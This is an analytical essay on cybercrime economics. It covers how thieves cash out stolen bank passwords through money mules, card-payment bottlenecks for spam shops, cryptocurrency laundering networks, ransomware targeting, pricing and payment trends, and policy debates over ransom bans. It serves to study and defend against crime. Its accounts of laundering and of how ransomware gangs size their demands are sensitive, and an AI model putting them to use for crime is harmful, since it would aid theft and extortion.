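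Herley and Florêncio's argument therefore holds for open channels but not for all criminal trade. *Measuring Cybercrime as a Service (CaaS) Offerings* (2021) confirmed that buyers and sellers of criminal services meet on forums, but found no evidence in its data that this trade had grown over time. Even a buyer who is sure that a bank password is genuine has to get the money out before the bank stops him.

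## Why is stolen access hard to turn into cash?

A thief who logs in to a stranger's bank account can send money from it, but the bank can usually reverse the payment, and its records show where the money went. To profit, the thief needs a payment that nobody can reverse, and preferably one that the police can't trace to him.

US Regulation E limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if she reports it within two days of discovering it, and most banks refund the full amount. Florêncio and Herley (2011) argued in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* that this guarantee alone shows that emptying an account must be hard. If a password were enough to send money irreversibly and without a trace, a dishonest customer could move her savings to a secret account, report a theft, and collect the same amount again from the bank. Banks can afford the guarantee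 only because they can reverse the payments that a password allows. Before they hand over cash or make another irreversible payment, they want the customer to appear in person with identification, or to use a card and PIN in front of a camera.

The argument applies less well to a foreign thief. The dishonest customer has to hide from a bank that knows her name, but a thief whose government won't arrest him may not care whether investigators can trace the money, as long as they can't get it back.

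A thief could open an account under a false name to receive the money, but he would need forged documents, and the bank would freeze the account soon after the first complaints. He could also take small amounts to avoid notice, but to have an even chance of stealing $10,000 undetected in 1,000 transfers of $10, the chance of detection would have to be below 0.07% for each transfer.

### Borrowing someone else's account

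Most thieves instead use money mules, whom they recruit with offers of work from home, for example as a "secret shopper" or an account manager for a foreign company. In Florêncio and Herley's example, the thief uses a stolen password to send $9,000 to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and forwards $8,100 by Western Union. The bank can reverse the transfer into the mule's account, but not the one the mule made in person and signed for. When the victim complains, the bank refunds her and takes the $9,000 back from the mule.

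Mules often can't repay this much. In an earlier paper, *Phishing and Money Mules*, Florêncio and Herley thought that banks probably recover about 30% of the money. The last column of the table applies that rate to their example:

| | Before anyone notices | If the mule repays everything | If the bank recovers 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | −$9,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Bank | $0 | $0 | −$6,300 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 | −$1,800 |
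| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

Florêncio and Herley concluded that the thief really steals from the mule. But at their own recovery rate, the bank loses more than the mule, although the mule still owes the bank the money.

According to jabenninghoff's *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (2012), the cybercrime journalist Brian Krebs objected that the main victims are small and medium-sized businesses, which have to bear their own losses. Florêncio and Herley had accepted that Regulation E doesn't protect businesses, but thought there were too few of them to make password theft a huge industry. If thieves took $10,000 a year from 1% of the 1.25 million American businesses with 10 to 1,000 employees, they would make $125 million.

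Banks can often reverse thefts from organisations too. Florêncio and Herley list five cases, reported by Krebs, in which thieves took about $5 million in total and banks blocked or recovered about $4 million. These cases aren't a random sample, and the remaining losses could still be serious. In one case, thieves took $1.9 million from a company called Experi-Metal and banks reversed $1.34 million, leaving $560,000 missing.

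### Plenty of passwords, few mules

Stealing passwords is much easier to automate than recruiting mules. Researchers watched the Torpig botnet collect 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, a rate of about 303,000 a year. Krebs, who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, found that most handled only one transfer and earned the gang slightly less than $10,000. At that rate, Torpig's operators would have needed some 300,000 mules a year to use every password. Cisco estimated in 2010 that stolen credentials could outnumber those the available mules could handle by as much as 10,000 to one.

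When both passwords and mules are necessary, the scarcer of the two limits the number of thefts:

*number of transfers = the smaller of (usable passwords) and (mules × transfers per mule)*

Suppose a gang has 10,000 usable passwords and 50 mules. Each mule can receive one transfer of $9,000 and forward $8,100, but banks stop half the transfers in time. The gang makes 25 × $8,100, or $202,500. Stealing another 10,000 passwords would not increase that amount, because the gang has nobody to receive the extra transfers. Recruiting 50 more mules would double it to $405,000.

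If better login security halved the number of stolen passwords to 5,000, the gang would still make $202,500. Its income would start to fall only once it had fewer than 50 usable passwords. Florêncio and Herley compared stolen credentials to a large lake that drains through a narrow pipe, and argued that reducing the flow into the lake might not reduce the harm at all. They thought banks would do better to detect fraudulent transfers and make mules harder to recruit.

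Extra passwords could help the gang a little by giving it richer accounts to choose from. But a mule can move only a limited amount of money. If he suddenly receives and forwards a large sum, his bank may become suspicious, and he may be tempted to keep the money.

The number of mules isn't really fixed either, since a gang that needs more can offer better pay. FinCEN, the US Treasury agency that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, found that Chinese students in the United States may lend their accounts to laundering networks for a fee. It linked $13.8 billion in suspected laundering to such students, according to the news site AML Intelligence. Much of that money may come from crimes other than hacking, but the amount suggests that launderers can find many mules if they pay for them. The shortage of mules therefore makes cashing out more expensive but doesn't permanently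 limit it.

Florêncio and Herley also took the low price of stolen passwords as a sign that mules are scarce. This is weak evidence, because their earlier argument about dishonest sellers would also explain the low price. Phishers' choice of targets is better evidence. In 2007, 40% of phishing sites imitated PayPal, which handled $12 billion in payments that year. The four largest American investment firms managed more than $4 trillion but attracted less than 1% of phishing attacks. One of them, Fidelity, let customers log in with only a username and password, while PayPal offered stronger protection to those who wanted it. Florêncio and Herley argue that phishers preferred PayPal because it exists to send money to strangers, whereas people rarely move money out of savings at Fidelity. Phishers may also have preferred PayPal because an email to a random person was more likely to reach one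 of its customers.

### Three banks behind most of the spam

Sellers of counterfeit goods don't need mules, because their customers want to pay them. But most customers pay by card, so sellers need a bank to accept card payments for them. That bank is liable if a customer disputes a payment after the seller has disappeared, so many banks refuse risky businesses. According to *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani et al., 2012), an ordinary shop might pay under 2% of each sale for card processing, while a high-risk seller might pay 10% or more. The bank also commonly holds back 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for three to six months to cover disputes.

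In work published in 2011, the same group made 76 purchases from sites advertised by spam and traced the payments with a card issuer's help. Three banks handled payments for the sites advertised in more than 95% of the spam emails the group studied, which made the banks a promising place to intervene. A spammer can replace a web address that stops working within minutes for a few dollars, but if he loses his bank, he may need weeks to find another and may lose hundreds of thousands of dollars in withheld revenue.

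Card companies and brand owners then put this into practice. A brand owner would buy something from an illegal shop, and the card company would identify the shop's bank and threaten it with fines. Visa tightened its rules in June 2011, and in November a software manufacturer began filing complaints against the accounts that received payments for counterfeit copies.

McCoy and colleagues followed 25 pharmacy businesses and 15 software businesses for two years, during which they completed 429 purchases. Whenever a business stopped using an account, they checked what happened to the next purchase:

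| Next purchase | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |
| Number of accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

Complaints drove both kinds of business away from their banks, but only the software sellers became more likely to stop taking payments altogether. That last finding is based on just six accounts, but messages between the sellers support it. In late November 2011, one business told its advertisers that it was closing until it found a new bank. A participant on a Russian-language forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era", where "OEM" was the trade's name for counterfeit software.

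McCoy and colleagues thought the software campaign worked because it targeted every seller and each new account they opened. Complaints against pharmacies were less thorough, and the pharmacies were larger and more profitable.

The surviving sellers adapted, but lost some business in doing so. Some pharmacies demanded photo identification to keep out undercover buyers, and one advertiser complained that only about 10% of his orders now went through. Two software sellers stopped selling the products of the company that was complaining. Others disguised their sales, including one that routed them through the account of a car rental agency in Spain. In 2010, close to 90% of pharmacy payments were correctly labeled as medicines, but by the last two months of the study about 70% were falsely labeled. Some sellers tried PayPal or Bitcoin, apparently without success, because customers were used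 to paying by card.

The improved screening also makes failed purchases harder to interpret. The seller may have lost his bank, or he may have recognised the researchers.

### Payments that nobody can reverse

Thieves don't need mules to move cryptocurrency, because a Bitcoin payment goes directly from one address to another and no bank can cancel it. But a public ledger shows everyone the amount and both addresses, though not the owners' names. Investigators can follow stolen coins until they reach a business that knows its customers' identities, such as an exchange that swaps cryptocurrency for dollars, and ask it to freeze the account. A thief with a few hundred dollars in Bitcoin might find someone who will take it without asking questions, but one with $50 million needs exchanges, brokers or professional launderers.

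The analytics company Chainalysis estimated that criminals laundered $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, up from $10 billion in 2020. Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of the 2025 total, according to The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto*. The networks advertise on the messaging service Telegram and use "guarantee" platforms that hold money in escrow, as some criminal forums do. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reported that they had grown from a handful of active wallets a few years earlier to nearly 1,800.

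Launderers seem to be avoiding businesses that can freeze their money. Since 2020, criminal funds flowing to the Chinese-language laundering networks have grown 7,325 times faster than those flowing to centralised exchanges, according to Unchained's *Chinese Language Networks Now Power a Fifth of Crypto Money Laundering*. The ratio is large partly because the networks started from almost nothing. The networks still use mules. Chainalysis lists informal brokers and "money mule motorcades" among their services, according to the news aggregator TodayOnChain.

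The size of this business is very uncertain. Another analytics company, TRM, estimated that Chinese laundering networks had processed over $100 billion, at least six times Chainalysis's figure. The Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory Open Source Reporting on Risks Posed by Digital Assets* cites both estimates as if they agreed. The companies may have counted different periods or different kinds of transactions. Both sell services for tracing cryptocurrency.

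Official figures don't settle this question, because they cover other crimes and other kinds of money. FinCEN analysed 137,153 reports from 2020 to 2024, covering about $312 billion in transactions with suspected links to Chinese laundering networks, according to Cohen Milstein's *FinCEN Issues New Advisories* (2025). The agency later received over 500 more reports, covering about $7.1 billion, according to its announcement *Treasury Convenes Financial Institutions and Law Enforcement*. The reports describe banks' suspicions, not proven crimes, and some of the money comes from the Mexican drug cartels covered by a FinCEN advisory (2025).

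The networks also have customers who aren't trying to hide the proceeds of crime. China restricts how much money people can take abroad, and Peña Gholam reported in *Chainalysis* that wealthy people who want to get round the limits supply much of the money the launderers need. A launderer can take a criminal's dollars in America and sell them to someone in China who wants dollars abroad, receiving yuan in China, so no money has to cross the border. The launderer can also earn something from the buyer, so he can presumably charge the criminal less. FinCEN's advisory, quoted in PYMNTS's *Chinese Money Laundering Networks Flagged as ‘Severe Threat’ by FinCEN*, attributes the networks' success to their speed and their willingness to absorb losses and take risks for clients.

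For a hacker, professional laundering turns a difficult task into a fee. Let *R* be the amount he steals, *s* the share that exchanges or the police freeze, *f* the launderer's fee on the rest, and *C* the cost of the attack. His profit is:

*R × (1 − s) × (1 − f) − C*

Suppose an attacker spends $50,000 on an attack that brings in $1 million. If the authorities freeze half of it and the launderer charges 30% of the rest, the attacker keeps $350,000, a profit of $300,000. With half the money frozen, the launderer would have to charge more than 90% to make the attack unprofitable. But someone who spends $900 to steal $1,000 would lose money with any fee above 10%, even if nobody froze anything. Fees and freezes therefore mainly stop attacks that were barely profitable anyway, and do much less to stop large thefts unless launderers can't handle the amount at all.

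Plenitude Consulting's *US Treasury Releases 2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* (2026) reports a Treasury finding that professional launderers make crime more profitable. We would expect this if the difficulty of cashing out had been limiting criminals, but it also suggests that the difficulty now limits them less.

### Crimes that avoid the problem

The claim that cashing out is the main limit on attackers is strongest for the theft of American consumers' bank passwords, the crime Florêncio and Herley studied. They said they didn't claim it applied elsewhere. The claim also fits illegal shops that rely on card payments, as long as somebody keeps closing the shops' accounts.

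Criminals can get cash more easily when the victim makes the payment. Regulation E protects people from transfers they didn't authorise, so a scammer who persuades someone to send the money herself faces fewer obstacles than a thief with her password. Extortionists also get the victim to pay, and ransomware gangs usually ask for cryptocurrency, which the victim can't take back.

Thieves who steal cryptocurrency directly only need to launder it, without first having to turn a stolen password into money. North Korean hackers do this on a large scale, and AI agents can now look for flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency automatically. In these cases, finding a way in may be harder than turning what was stolen into cash.

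Spies and saboteurs don't need to cash out. Florêncio and Herley suggested that hackers' shift from vandalism to theft was good news, because banks have centuries of practice defending against thieves. An attacker who wants to do damage can choose a victim with much less experience than a bank.

Criminals have paid very little for hijacked computers because it is hard to make money from an ordinary person's machine. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* cites a price of $100 to $180 per thousand machines in rich countries, or 10 to 18 cents each. But a saboteur who wiped one could destroy years of the owner's photographs or a week's work, and he wouldn't need to find a buyer.

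## Why did ransomware gangs turn to large organisations?

A ransomware gang sells victims access to their own data, so it doesn't need to find another buyer. A company may pay for the key that unlocks its order books and payroll files because it can't work without them, even though they may be worth nothing to a stranger. Victims usually pay in cryptocurrency, so the gang doesn't need money mules, but it still has to launder the proceeds.

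The victim, like someone buying stolen card numbers, has to pay before it knows what it is getting. *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (2021) therefore treats a gang's reliability as an important part of the bargaining. Victims will offer less to a gang that often fails to restore files. A gang can unlock a few files for free to show that its key works, but it has no similar way to prove that it has deleted stolen data.

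### From floppy disks to company networks

The first ransomware criminals had trouble getting paid. In 1989 Joseph Popp, an American biologist, mailed out thousands of floppy disks with a program that made a computer's files unusable. He demanded $189, payable to a post office box in Panama. Collecting money by post is slow and gives the police an address to watch. Later criminals asked for prepaid vouchers or premium-rate text messages, which worked only for small sums. The operators of CryptoLocker, which spread in 2013, accepted Bitcoin, so they could collect from victims in any country without a bank.

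For the next few years, gangs mostly infected as many computers as they could and asked each owner for a few hundred dollars. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) cites Symantec figures that put the average demand at $294 at the end of 2015 and $679 in 2016. The paper argued that most gangs were probably still asking far too little. Suppose eight victims out of ten would pay up to $200 and the other two up to $2,000. A gang that asks everyone for $200 gets $2,000 in total, while one that asks everyone for $2,000 gets $4,000, even though eight victims refuse. A gang that could tell the two groups apart and charge each its own price would get $5,600.

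It is hard to judge how much a private individual would pay. In the paper's data, women were willing to pay £326 on average and men £233, and age made little difference. Companies are easier to judge because many publish their revenue. From about 2018, gangs such as the one behind the Ryuk ransomware broke into whole company networks and demanded hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, which the security industry calls big-game hunting. In late 2019 the Maze gang also began to publish files stolen from victims who didn't pay, which put pressure even on companies that could restore their files from backups.

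### One company or a million people

A gang can compare the two kinds of attack by their expected profit:

*chance of getting in × chance of payment × ransom − cost of entry, negotiation and laundering*

For a mass campaign, the gang multiplies the first part by the number of people it attacks. All the figures in this comparison are invented:

| | Mass campaign | One large company |
|---|---|---|
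| Targets | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Chance of getting in | 0.1% | 20% |
| Chance that a victim pays | 10% | 40% |
| Ransom | $300 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected revenue | $30,000 | $80,000 |
| Cost of entry | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Average cost of negotiation | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Laundering, at 20% | $6,000 | $16,000 |
| Expected profit | $14,000 | $38,000 |

The company is worth almost three times as much to the gang as the million people, even though 92% of such attacks bring in nothing. The gang needs savings to get through the failures. If it attacks ten companies like this one, it spends about $260,000 before laundering costs and has a 43% chance of getting no ransom at all. The expected profit also depends heavily on victims' willingness to pay. If the chance of payment halves to 20%, the profit drops to $6,000, and at about 16% it falls to zero.

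Ransomware gangs clearly moved from individuals to organisations, but most of those organisations aren't giants. Coveware, which negotiates with extortionists on behalf of victims, described two business models in *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025). Some gangs make expensive, targeted attacks on large enterprises. Others, such as Akira, attack many mid-sized companies cheaply and demand smaller ransoms, and an above-average share of their victims pay. The median victim in Coveware's cases had 200 employees in the last quarter of 2025, according to *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026). By the second quarter of 2026 the median had risen to 750, and 19% of victims had more than 10,000 employees, according to *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). Even then, Coveware thought the pattern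 reflected repeatable attacks on many companies more than pure big-game hunting.

### How much to ask for

*On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017) models an organisation as paying only if the ransom is no higher than the loss it expects from the attack. Real victims also have to consider lost working time and the chance that the gang cheats them. Suppose a factory loses $100,000 for each day it is shut. It could restore its computers in twelve days from backups or in five with the gang's key, so the key would save it $700,000. If the key has an 80% chance of working, the factory should pay at most $560,000. If better backups cut the twelve days to six, that limit falls to $80,000.

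The gang can't see these numbers from outside, so it uses revenue as a rough guide. The journalist Brian Krebs found in leaked chats that Conti, a large gang, subscribed to business databases that list companies' earnings and insurance. A company whose insurer covers the ransom can agree to pay more than it could afford itself. A gang that has copied the company's files may find the insurance policy among them. Some gangs now study stolen files to make their threats more specific, and AI could make this work cheaper.

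Large companies receive large demands. Help Net Security's *Enterprise ransom demands nearly double with median hitting $2 million* (2026) reports on a survey by the security company Sophos, in which the median demand to enterprises nearly doubled to $2 million and the median payment reached $1.54 million, while both fell for mid-sized organisations. Among enterprises that disclosed both the demand and the payment, just over half paid less than the gang first asked for, but one in five paid more. Coveware found that a company's size doesn't reliably predict what it pays, and that the damage to its systems is a better guide. Both findings can be true if revenue mainly affects the opening demand and damage mainly affects the final payment.

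High demands may also discourage victims from paying. The blog DCOD's *Ransomware : moins de 10 % des victimes paient la rançon* (2026) reports that, in figures from the Ransomnews project, the median demand was $700,000 for victims who refused to pay and $250,000 for those who paid. However, the companies that receive the highest demands may also have the best backups and lawyers, which could make it easier for them to refuse.

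### Who gets the money

Few criminals can write ransomware, break into a network, bargain with executives and launder the proceeds on their own. In ransomware-as-a-service, a core group supplies the software and usually a website for publishing stolen data, and independent "affiliates" carry out the attacks. Affiliates usually keep 70% to 80% of the ransom, according to *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). They therefore bear most of the risk of failed attacks, while the core group collects a share of every ransom paid.

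Core groups compete for good affiliates. The founder of The Gentlemen seems to have led a team of affiliates for its rival Qilin until he and Qilin fell out over an unpaid share. He took the dispute to an underground forum and lost, then started his own group and offered affiliates 90% of each ransom. On a $1 million ransom, they would earn $100,000 to $200,000 more than at the usual rates. In the third quarter of 2026, The Gentlemen claimed 20 more attacks than Qilin.

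Affiliates can also buy access to a network from an initial access broker, a criminal who breaks into networks to sell that access. The average price fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to data from the security company Darkweb IQ reported in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* (2026). Chainalysis, in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026), estimated that brokers received at least $14 million in 2025 and that gangs received almost 58 times as much. Chainalysis took this as a sign of a substantial return on investment. But the ratio is far from a profit margin, because many attackers get in without a broker, and those who buy access still have to pay for the rest of the attack and for attacks that fail.

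Conti was organised more like an ordinary company. After it declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, somebody leaked its internal chats. *Money Over Morals* (2023) used them to study how Conti recruited people, divided their work and paid their salaries. Conti split ransoms in a regular pattern, so the researchers searched Bitcoin's public ledger for that pattern and found another $83.9 million in likely ransom payments. They also found that Conti's associates sent much of their salary to exchanges that check customers' identities, which made the associates easier to trace.

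### How many victims pay

Coveware and Chainalysis publish most of the data on ransom payments, and both have something to sell. Coveware counts only the cases it handles, and its owner, Veeam, sells backup software. Chainalysis, which sells tracing services, adds up payments to addresses it has linked to gangs, so its totals grow as it identifies more addresses.

In 2019 most victims paid. ThaiCERT's *Ransomware Trends in 2026 Shift Toward Data Extortion Without File Encryption* (2026) gives 76% for that year, while Briefly's *No one pays ransomware demands anymore* attributes a peak of around 85% to Coveware. The two figures may cover different parts of the year. The share had fallen to 28% by early 2024 and 23% by the third quarter of 2025, as Paganini (2025) reported in *Ransomware payments hit record low*. It reached 19% in the second quarter of 2026, a Coveware specialist told ASCII.jp's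 *「身代金を払えば復元できる」は過去の幻想* (2026). The latest report, Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), describes a slight rise that it considers normal variation. The table gives Coveware's figures, with the amounts for the first quarter of 2026 worked out from the changes it reported for the second:

| Quarter | Share of victims who paid | Average payment | Median payment |
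|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 23% | $377,000 | $140,000 |
| Q4 2025 | About 20% | $592,000 | $325,000 |
| Q1 2026 | Above 19% | About $681,000 | $300,000 |
| Q2 2026 | 19% | $1,881,000 | $150,000 |
| Q3 2026 | Slightly above Q2 | $1,025,000 | $400,000 |

A few huge payments sometimes raise the average ransom while the median falls. In the second quarter of 2026, a gang called Silent Ransom got such payments from law firms by threatening to publish their clients' secrets.

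Chainalysis found that the share of ransomware victims who paid fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 72.2% in 2023, about 63% in 2024 and 28% in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. The median payment in Chainalysis's 2025 data was nearly $60,000, far below Coveware's figures, probably because the data also include small payments by victims who never hired a negotiator.

Total payments have fallen less than the payment rate. Chainalysis counted a record of about $1.25 billion in 2023, then $892 million in 2024 and $820 million in 2025. The decline from 2024 to 2025 may not be real, because Chainalysis expects the 2025 figure to reach about $900 million, and it has already raised the 2024 figure from an initial $813 million. The 2025 total is somewhat below those for 2020 and 2021, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*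 (2026).

Other sources disagree about the trend in payment rates. The insurer Coalition (2026) found that 86% of its customers hit by ransomware in 2025 refused to pay, a record. But at S-RM, another company that helps victims respond, the share who paid rose from 14% in 2024 to 24% in 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that 48% of victims paid, close to its four-year average. Sophos counts only organisations whose files were encrypted, which have more reason to pay than those that stopped the attack earlier. If more victims stop attacks early, the overall payment rate can fall even if those with encrypted files pay as often as before.

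### More attacks, but no more money

Gangs listed 2,830 victims on their websites in the third quarter of 2026, the most on record, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026). The number of active groups rose from 91 to 117 in one quarter.

Some of the increase may come from the refusals themselves, because gangs publish data mainly to punish victims who don't pay. Suppose they attack 1,000 organisations and list everyone who refuses. They would list 370 names if 63% paid, but 720 if only 28% did, with no change in the number of attacks. Gangs also repost old victims and copy names from their rivals' sites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) reports that the research firm Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks, of which victims had confirmed only 247. These doubts also apply to Chainalysis's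 payment rate, which seems to depend partly on the number of claimed victims.

Still, gangs may well be attacking more often, because attacks have become cheaper. Many now steal data without encrypting anything, which takes less work. In the invented example above, halving the chance of payment cut the profit from an attack to $6,000. If the cost of entry also falls from $25,000 to $10,000, the profit rises to $21,000. With $260,000 to spend before laundering, the gang could then attack 23 companies instead of ten. Even though each victim is less likely to pay, it could expect to earn $483,000, compared with $380,000 before either change.

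Larger ransoms also help make up for refusals. If Chainalysis's figures are right, attacks rose by half in 2025 while the payment rate fell from 63% to 28%, so about a third fewer victims paid. Since total payments fell by only 8%, the average ransom paid must have risen by nearly 40%. Newcomers may join even when the industry's returns are falling, because each gang cares about its own income.

### Why victims refuse

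Backups reduce the value of a decryption key, and this is the usual explanation for why gangs turned to large organisations. But in 2025, 69% of S-RM's clients had mostly usable backups, and the share who paid still rose. Backups can't stop a gang from publishing stolen data, and S-RM confirmed data theft in 80% of its cases.

The history of one gang, Cl0p, makes it possible to look at refusals that have little to do with backups. Cl0p buys or finds a zero-day in software that many companies use to store or transfer files, copies data from as many of them as it can, and extorts each one separately without encrypting anything. Coveware estimated the results from its own cases, and the last column multiplies its estimates:

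| Campaign | Organisations affected | Share who paid | Number who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | Over 100 | About 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100 to 150 | About 20% | 20 to 30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000 to 3,000 | About 2.5% | 50 to 75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None recorded | None recorded |

MOVEit may have brought Cl0p more payments than Accellion, even though a much smaller share of victims paid, because it affected so many more organisations. Coveware points out that many MOVEit victims could work out for themselves what Cl0p had taken, and that the Cleo data wasn't very sensitive. Neither was true of Cl0p's 2025 campaign against users of Oracle's business software, yet Coveware recorded one of the lowest levels of payment of any Cl0p campaign. It concluded that companies had learned that paying achieves little, because they still have to report the breach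 and the data doesn't reliably stay secret.

Victims have good reason to distrust the gangs. When police took over the LockBit gang's servers in 2024, they found data the gang had promised to delete. The South African company MIP Holdings paid The Gentlemen to delete its data in 2026, and the gang later began extorting MIP's clients. Another victim paid eight times, according to ASCII.jp. Silent Ransom's leaked chats revealed the names of victims who had paid to keep their breaches secret.

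The evidence for distrust is mixed, however. If distrust were the main cause, victims of pure data theft should be the least likely to pay. In the second quarter of 2026, 15% of them paid, compared with 19% of all Coveware's clients. But in the last quarter of 2025, about 25% of them paid, compared with 20% overall.

Chainalysis also credits police action and stricter regulation. Police can reduce payments indirectly by exposing gangs' lies, as they did with LockBit. Victims and their insurers also risk penalties if they pay a gang under sanctions. These causes overlap, and the figures don't separate their effects. Better backups probably explain much of the decline since 2019, when most gangs relied on encryption, while distrust better explains what happened to Cl0p.

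### Should governments ban ransom payments?

The main argument for banning ransom payments is that a victim who pays may save its own business but also helps fund attacks on others. North Carolina forbids its public bodies to pay, and the British government has proposed a similar ban for the public sector, according to DCOD. If organisations could credibly promise never to pay, attackers would expect to lose money by extorting them.

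Supporters of a ban on ransom payments can point out that public bodies often pay. In the Sophos survey, 72% of local and state governments whose data attackers had encrypted paid, the highest share of any sector. Opponents can use the same figure to argue that a ban would hit the organisations least able to recover without paying. Refusing to pay can also do serious harm. After the Berlin state government refused to pay the Rhysida gang in 2026, the gang published more than five terabytes of data, including citizens' personal information.

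Long interruptions can cost far more than a ransom. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the economy about $2.5 billion, three times the ransoms Chainalysis counted worldwide that year. If a ban on ransom payments prolonged even one such interruption, it would be expensive, but preventing one would save a lot.

Cl0p's recent activity suggests that refusing to pay may not be enough on its own to stop attacks quickly. After two campaigns in which almost nobody seems to have paid, the gang claimed 48 attacks in the third quarter of 2026, up from one in the second, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A gang might keep trying because attacks are cheap, or because it hopes the next victims will be more frightened.

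Opponents also expect a ban to make victims pay in secret, which would leave the police knowing less about the gangs. Secrecy is already common. Of more than 9,500 incidents that Ransomnews collected from 2018 to August 2026, only 1,748 had a public statement on whether the victim had paid. DCOD says the bans have encouraged organisations to refuse openly, but a count of public statements can't show how many others paid quietly.

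A ban on ransom payments that covered only the public sector would probably reduce gangs' income only slightly. Healthcare and government together made up just over a tenth of the victims listed in the third quarter of 2026, and the security company Check Point thinks that gangs mostly attack whoever is easiest to get into, regardless of sector. They might therefore keep breaking into public bodies by accident and publish the data when nobody paid. A ban covering all organisations would threaten far more of their income. But if lawmakers exempted hospitals, where a long interruption can endanger patients, gangs would have a reason to concentrate on them.

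## Does making crime harder and less rewarding reduce cyberattacks?

Lawmakers who ban ransom payments hope to prevent a crime by taking away its reward. Criminologists have studied this approach for decades, mostly for crimes such as burglary and car theft, and some have tested it against cyberattacks.

In the 1980s, the criminologists Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke developed a rational choice theory of crime. They argued that offenders expect some benefit from a crime and compare it with the effort and the risk of getting caught. They didn't think offenders calculate carefully. For example, a burglar in a hurry picks a house that looks empty rather than the most profitable house in the city. The benefit doesn't have to be money, so the theory covers more offenders than Herley's profit condition.

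Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed routine activity theory in 1979. They assumed that some people are willing to steal and asked when those people get the chance. In their account, a crime happens when a willing offender meets a suitable target and there is no "capable guardian" to prevent it. The theory helped explain why burglary in the United States rose in the 1960s even though people were getting richer. More homes stood empty during the day, and they contained more goods that were easy to carry away. On the internet, the offender and the target don't have to be in the same place, and the guardian may be a mail filter or a bank's fraud department.

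### Five ways to discourage a crime

Both theories suggest that people can prevent crimes by changing the situations in which they happen, even if the offenders stay the same. Clarke called this situational crime prevention. His 1997 scheme had four aims, which he and Graeme Newman later applied to online shopping. Cornish and Clarke added a fifth, reducing provocations. The examples in the table show what each could mean online:

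| Aim | Example |
|---|---|
| Raise the effort | A shop asks for a second proof of identity when somebody logs in from a new device |
| Raise the risk | A shop keeps records of where it sent each order, so the police can trace a fraudster |
| Cut the reward | A shop doesn't store card numbers, so an intruder finds none to steal |
| Reduce provocations | A games company separates players who taunt each other, because some people pay for attacks on their opponents |
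| Remove excuses | The police tell people who search for attack services that using them is illegal |

A defence that blocks only some attacks can be enough if attacks are also costly or unrewarding. Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*, give a condition for this. Let *c* be the cost of an attack, *b* the benefit if it succeeds and *p* the chance that the defence stops it. Attacks on defended targets no longer pay when:

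*p > 1 − c/b*

If an attack costs $100 and a success brings in $1,000, defenders have to stop at least 90% of attacks to make them unprofitable on average. Raising the attacker's cost to $200 lowers that threshold to 80%, and also halving the benefit to $500 lowers it to 60%. This calculation restates Herley's profit condition, so it can't show whether real attackers respond to such changes.

### Why attackers keep using old exploits

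An attacker who dislikes effort should avoid developing a new exploit while an old one still brings in money. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, tested this idea on people who attack large numbers of computers. In their model, developing an exploit is expensive but using it again costs very little. If a share *θ* of *N* computers has a certain flaw and owners fix it at a rate *λ*, the number still open to attack after time *t* is:

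*N · θ · e^(−λt)*

The attacker therefore loses targets gradually and has to decide when to pay for a new exploit. Suppose his current exploit works on 100,000 computers and he earns $1 from each, while another would cost $20,000 to develop. If the new exploit used a different flaw in the same version of the same program, it would work on the same 100,000 computers and earn him nothing extra. If it worked on 50,000 other computers, he would make a $30,000 profit on it. Allodi and colleagues predicted that mass attackers would use only one exploit per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and change exploits slowly.

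The researchers tested these predictions with records from the security company Symantec that covered more than a million computers for up to three years, ending in 2013. They couldn't watch attackers make decisions, so they looked at pairs of attacks on the same computer and checked whether the later one used the same flaw. In every category of software, the most common type of pair used the same flaw twice. About 800 days had to pass before the later attack was more likely to use a new flaw than the old one. Even when the attacks were 1,000 days apart, about 20% of pairs used the same flaw.

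Internet Explorer was only an apparent exception to the model. Attackers used two different flaws in the same version, but when Allodi and colleagues compared the published code for the two exploits, they found that one was mostly a rearrangement of the other with different variable names. The extra exploit had taken almost no work to develop, which is consistent with the model.

The results fit an attacker who avoids work, but they could have other explanations. There may be only a few people who can write good exploits, and they may not have time to write more. Attackers may also struggle to find the suppliers they need. The statistical model explained only about a tenth of the variation in the number of computers attacked, and the data are old and come from one company's customers.

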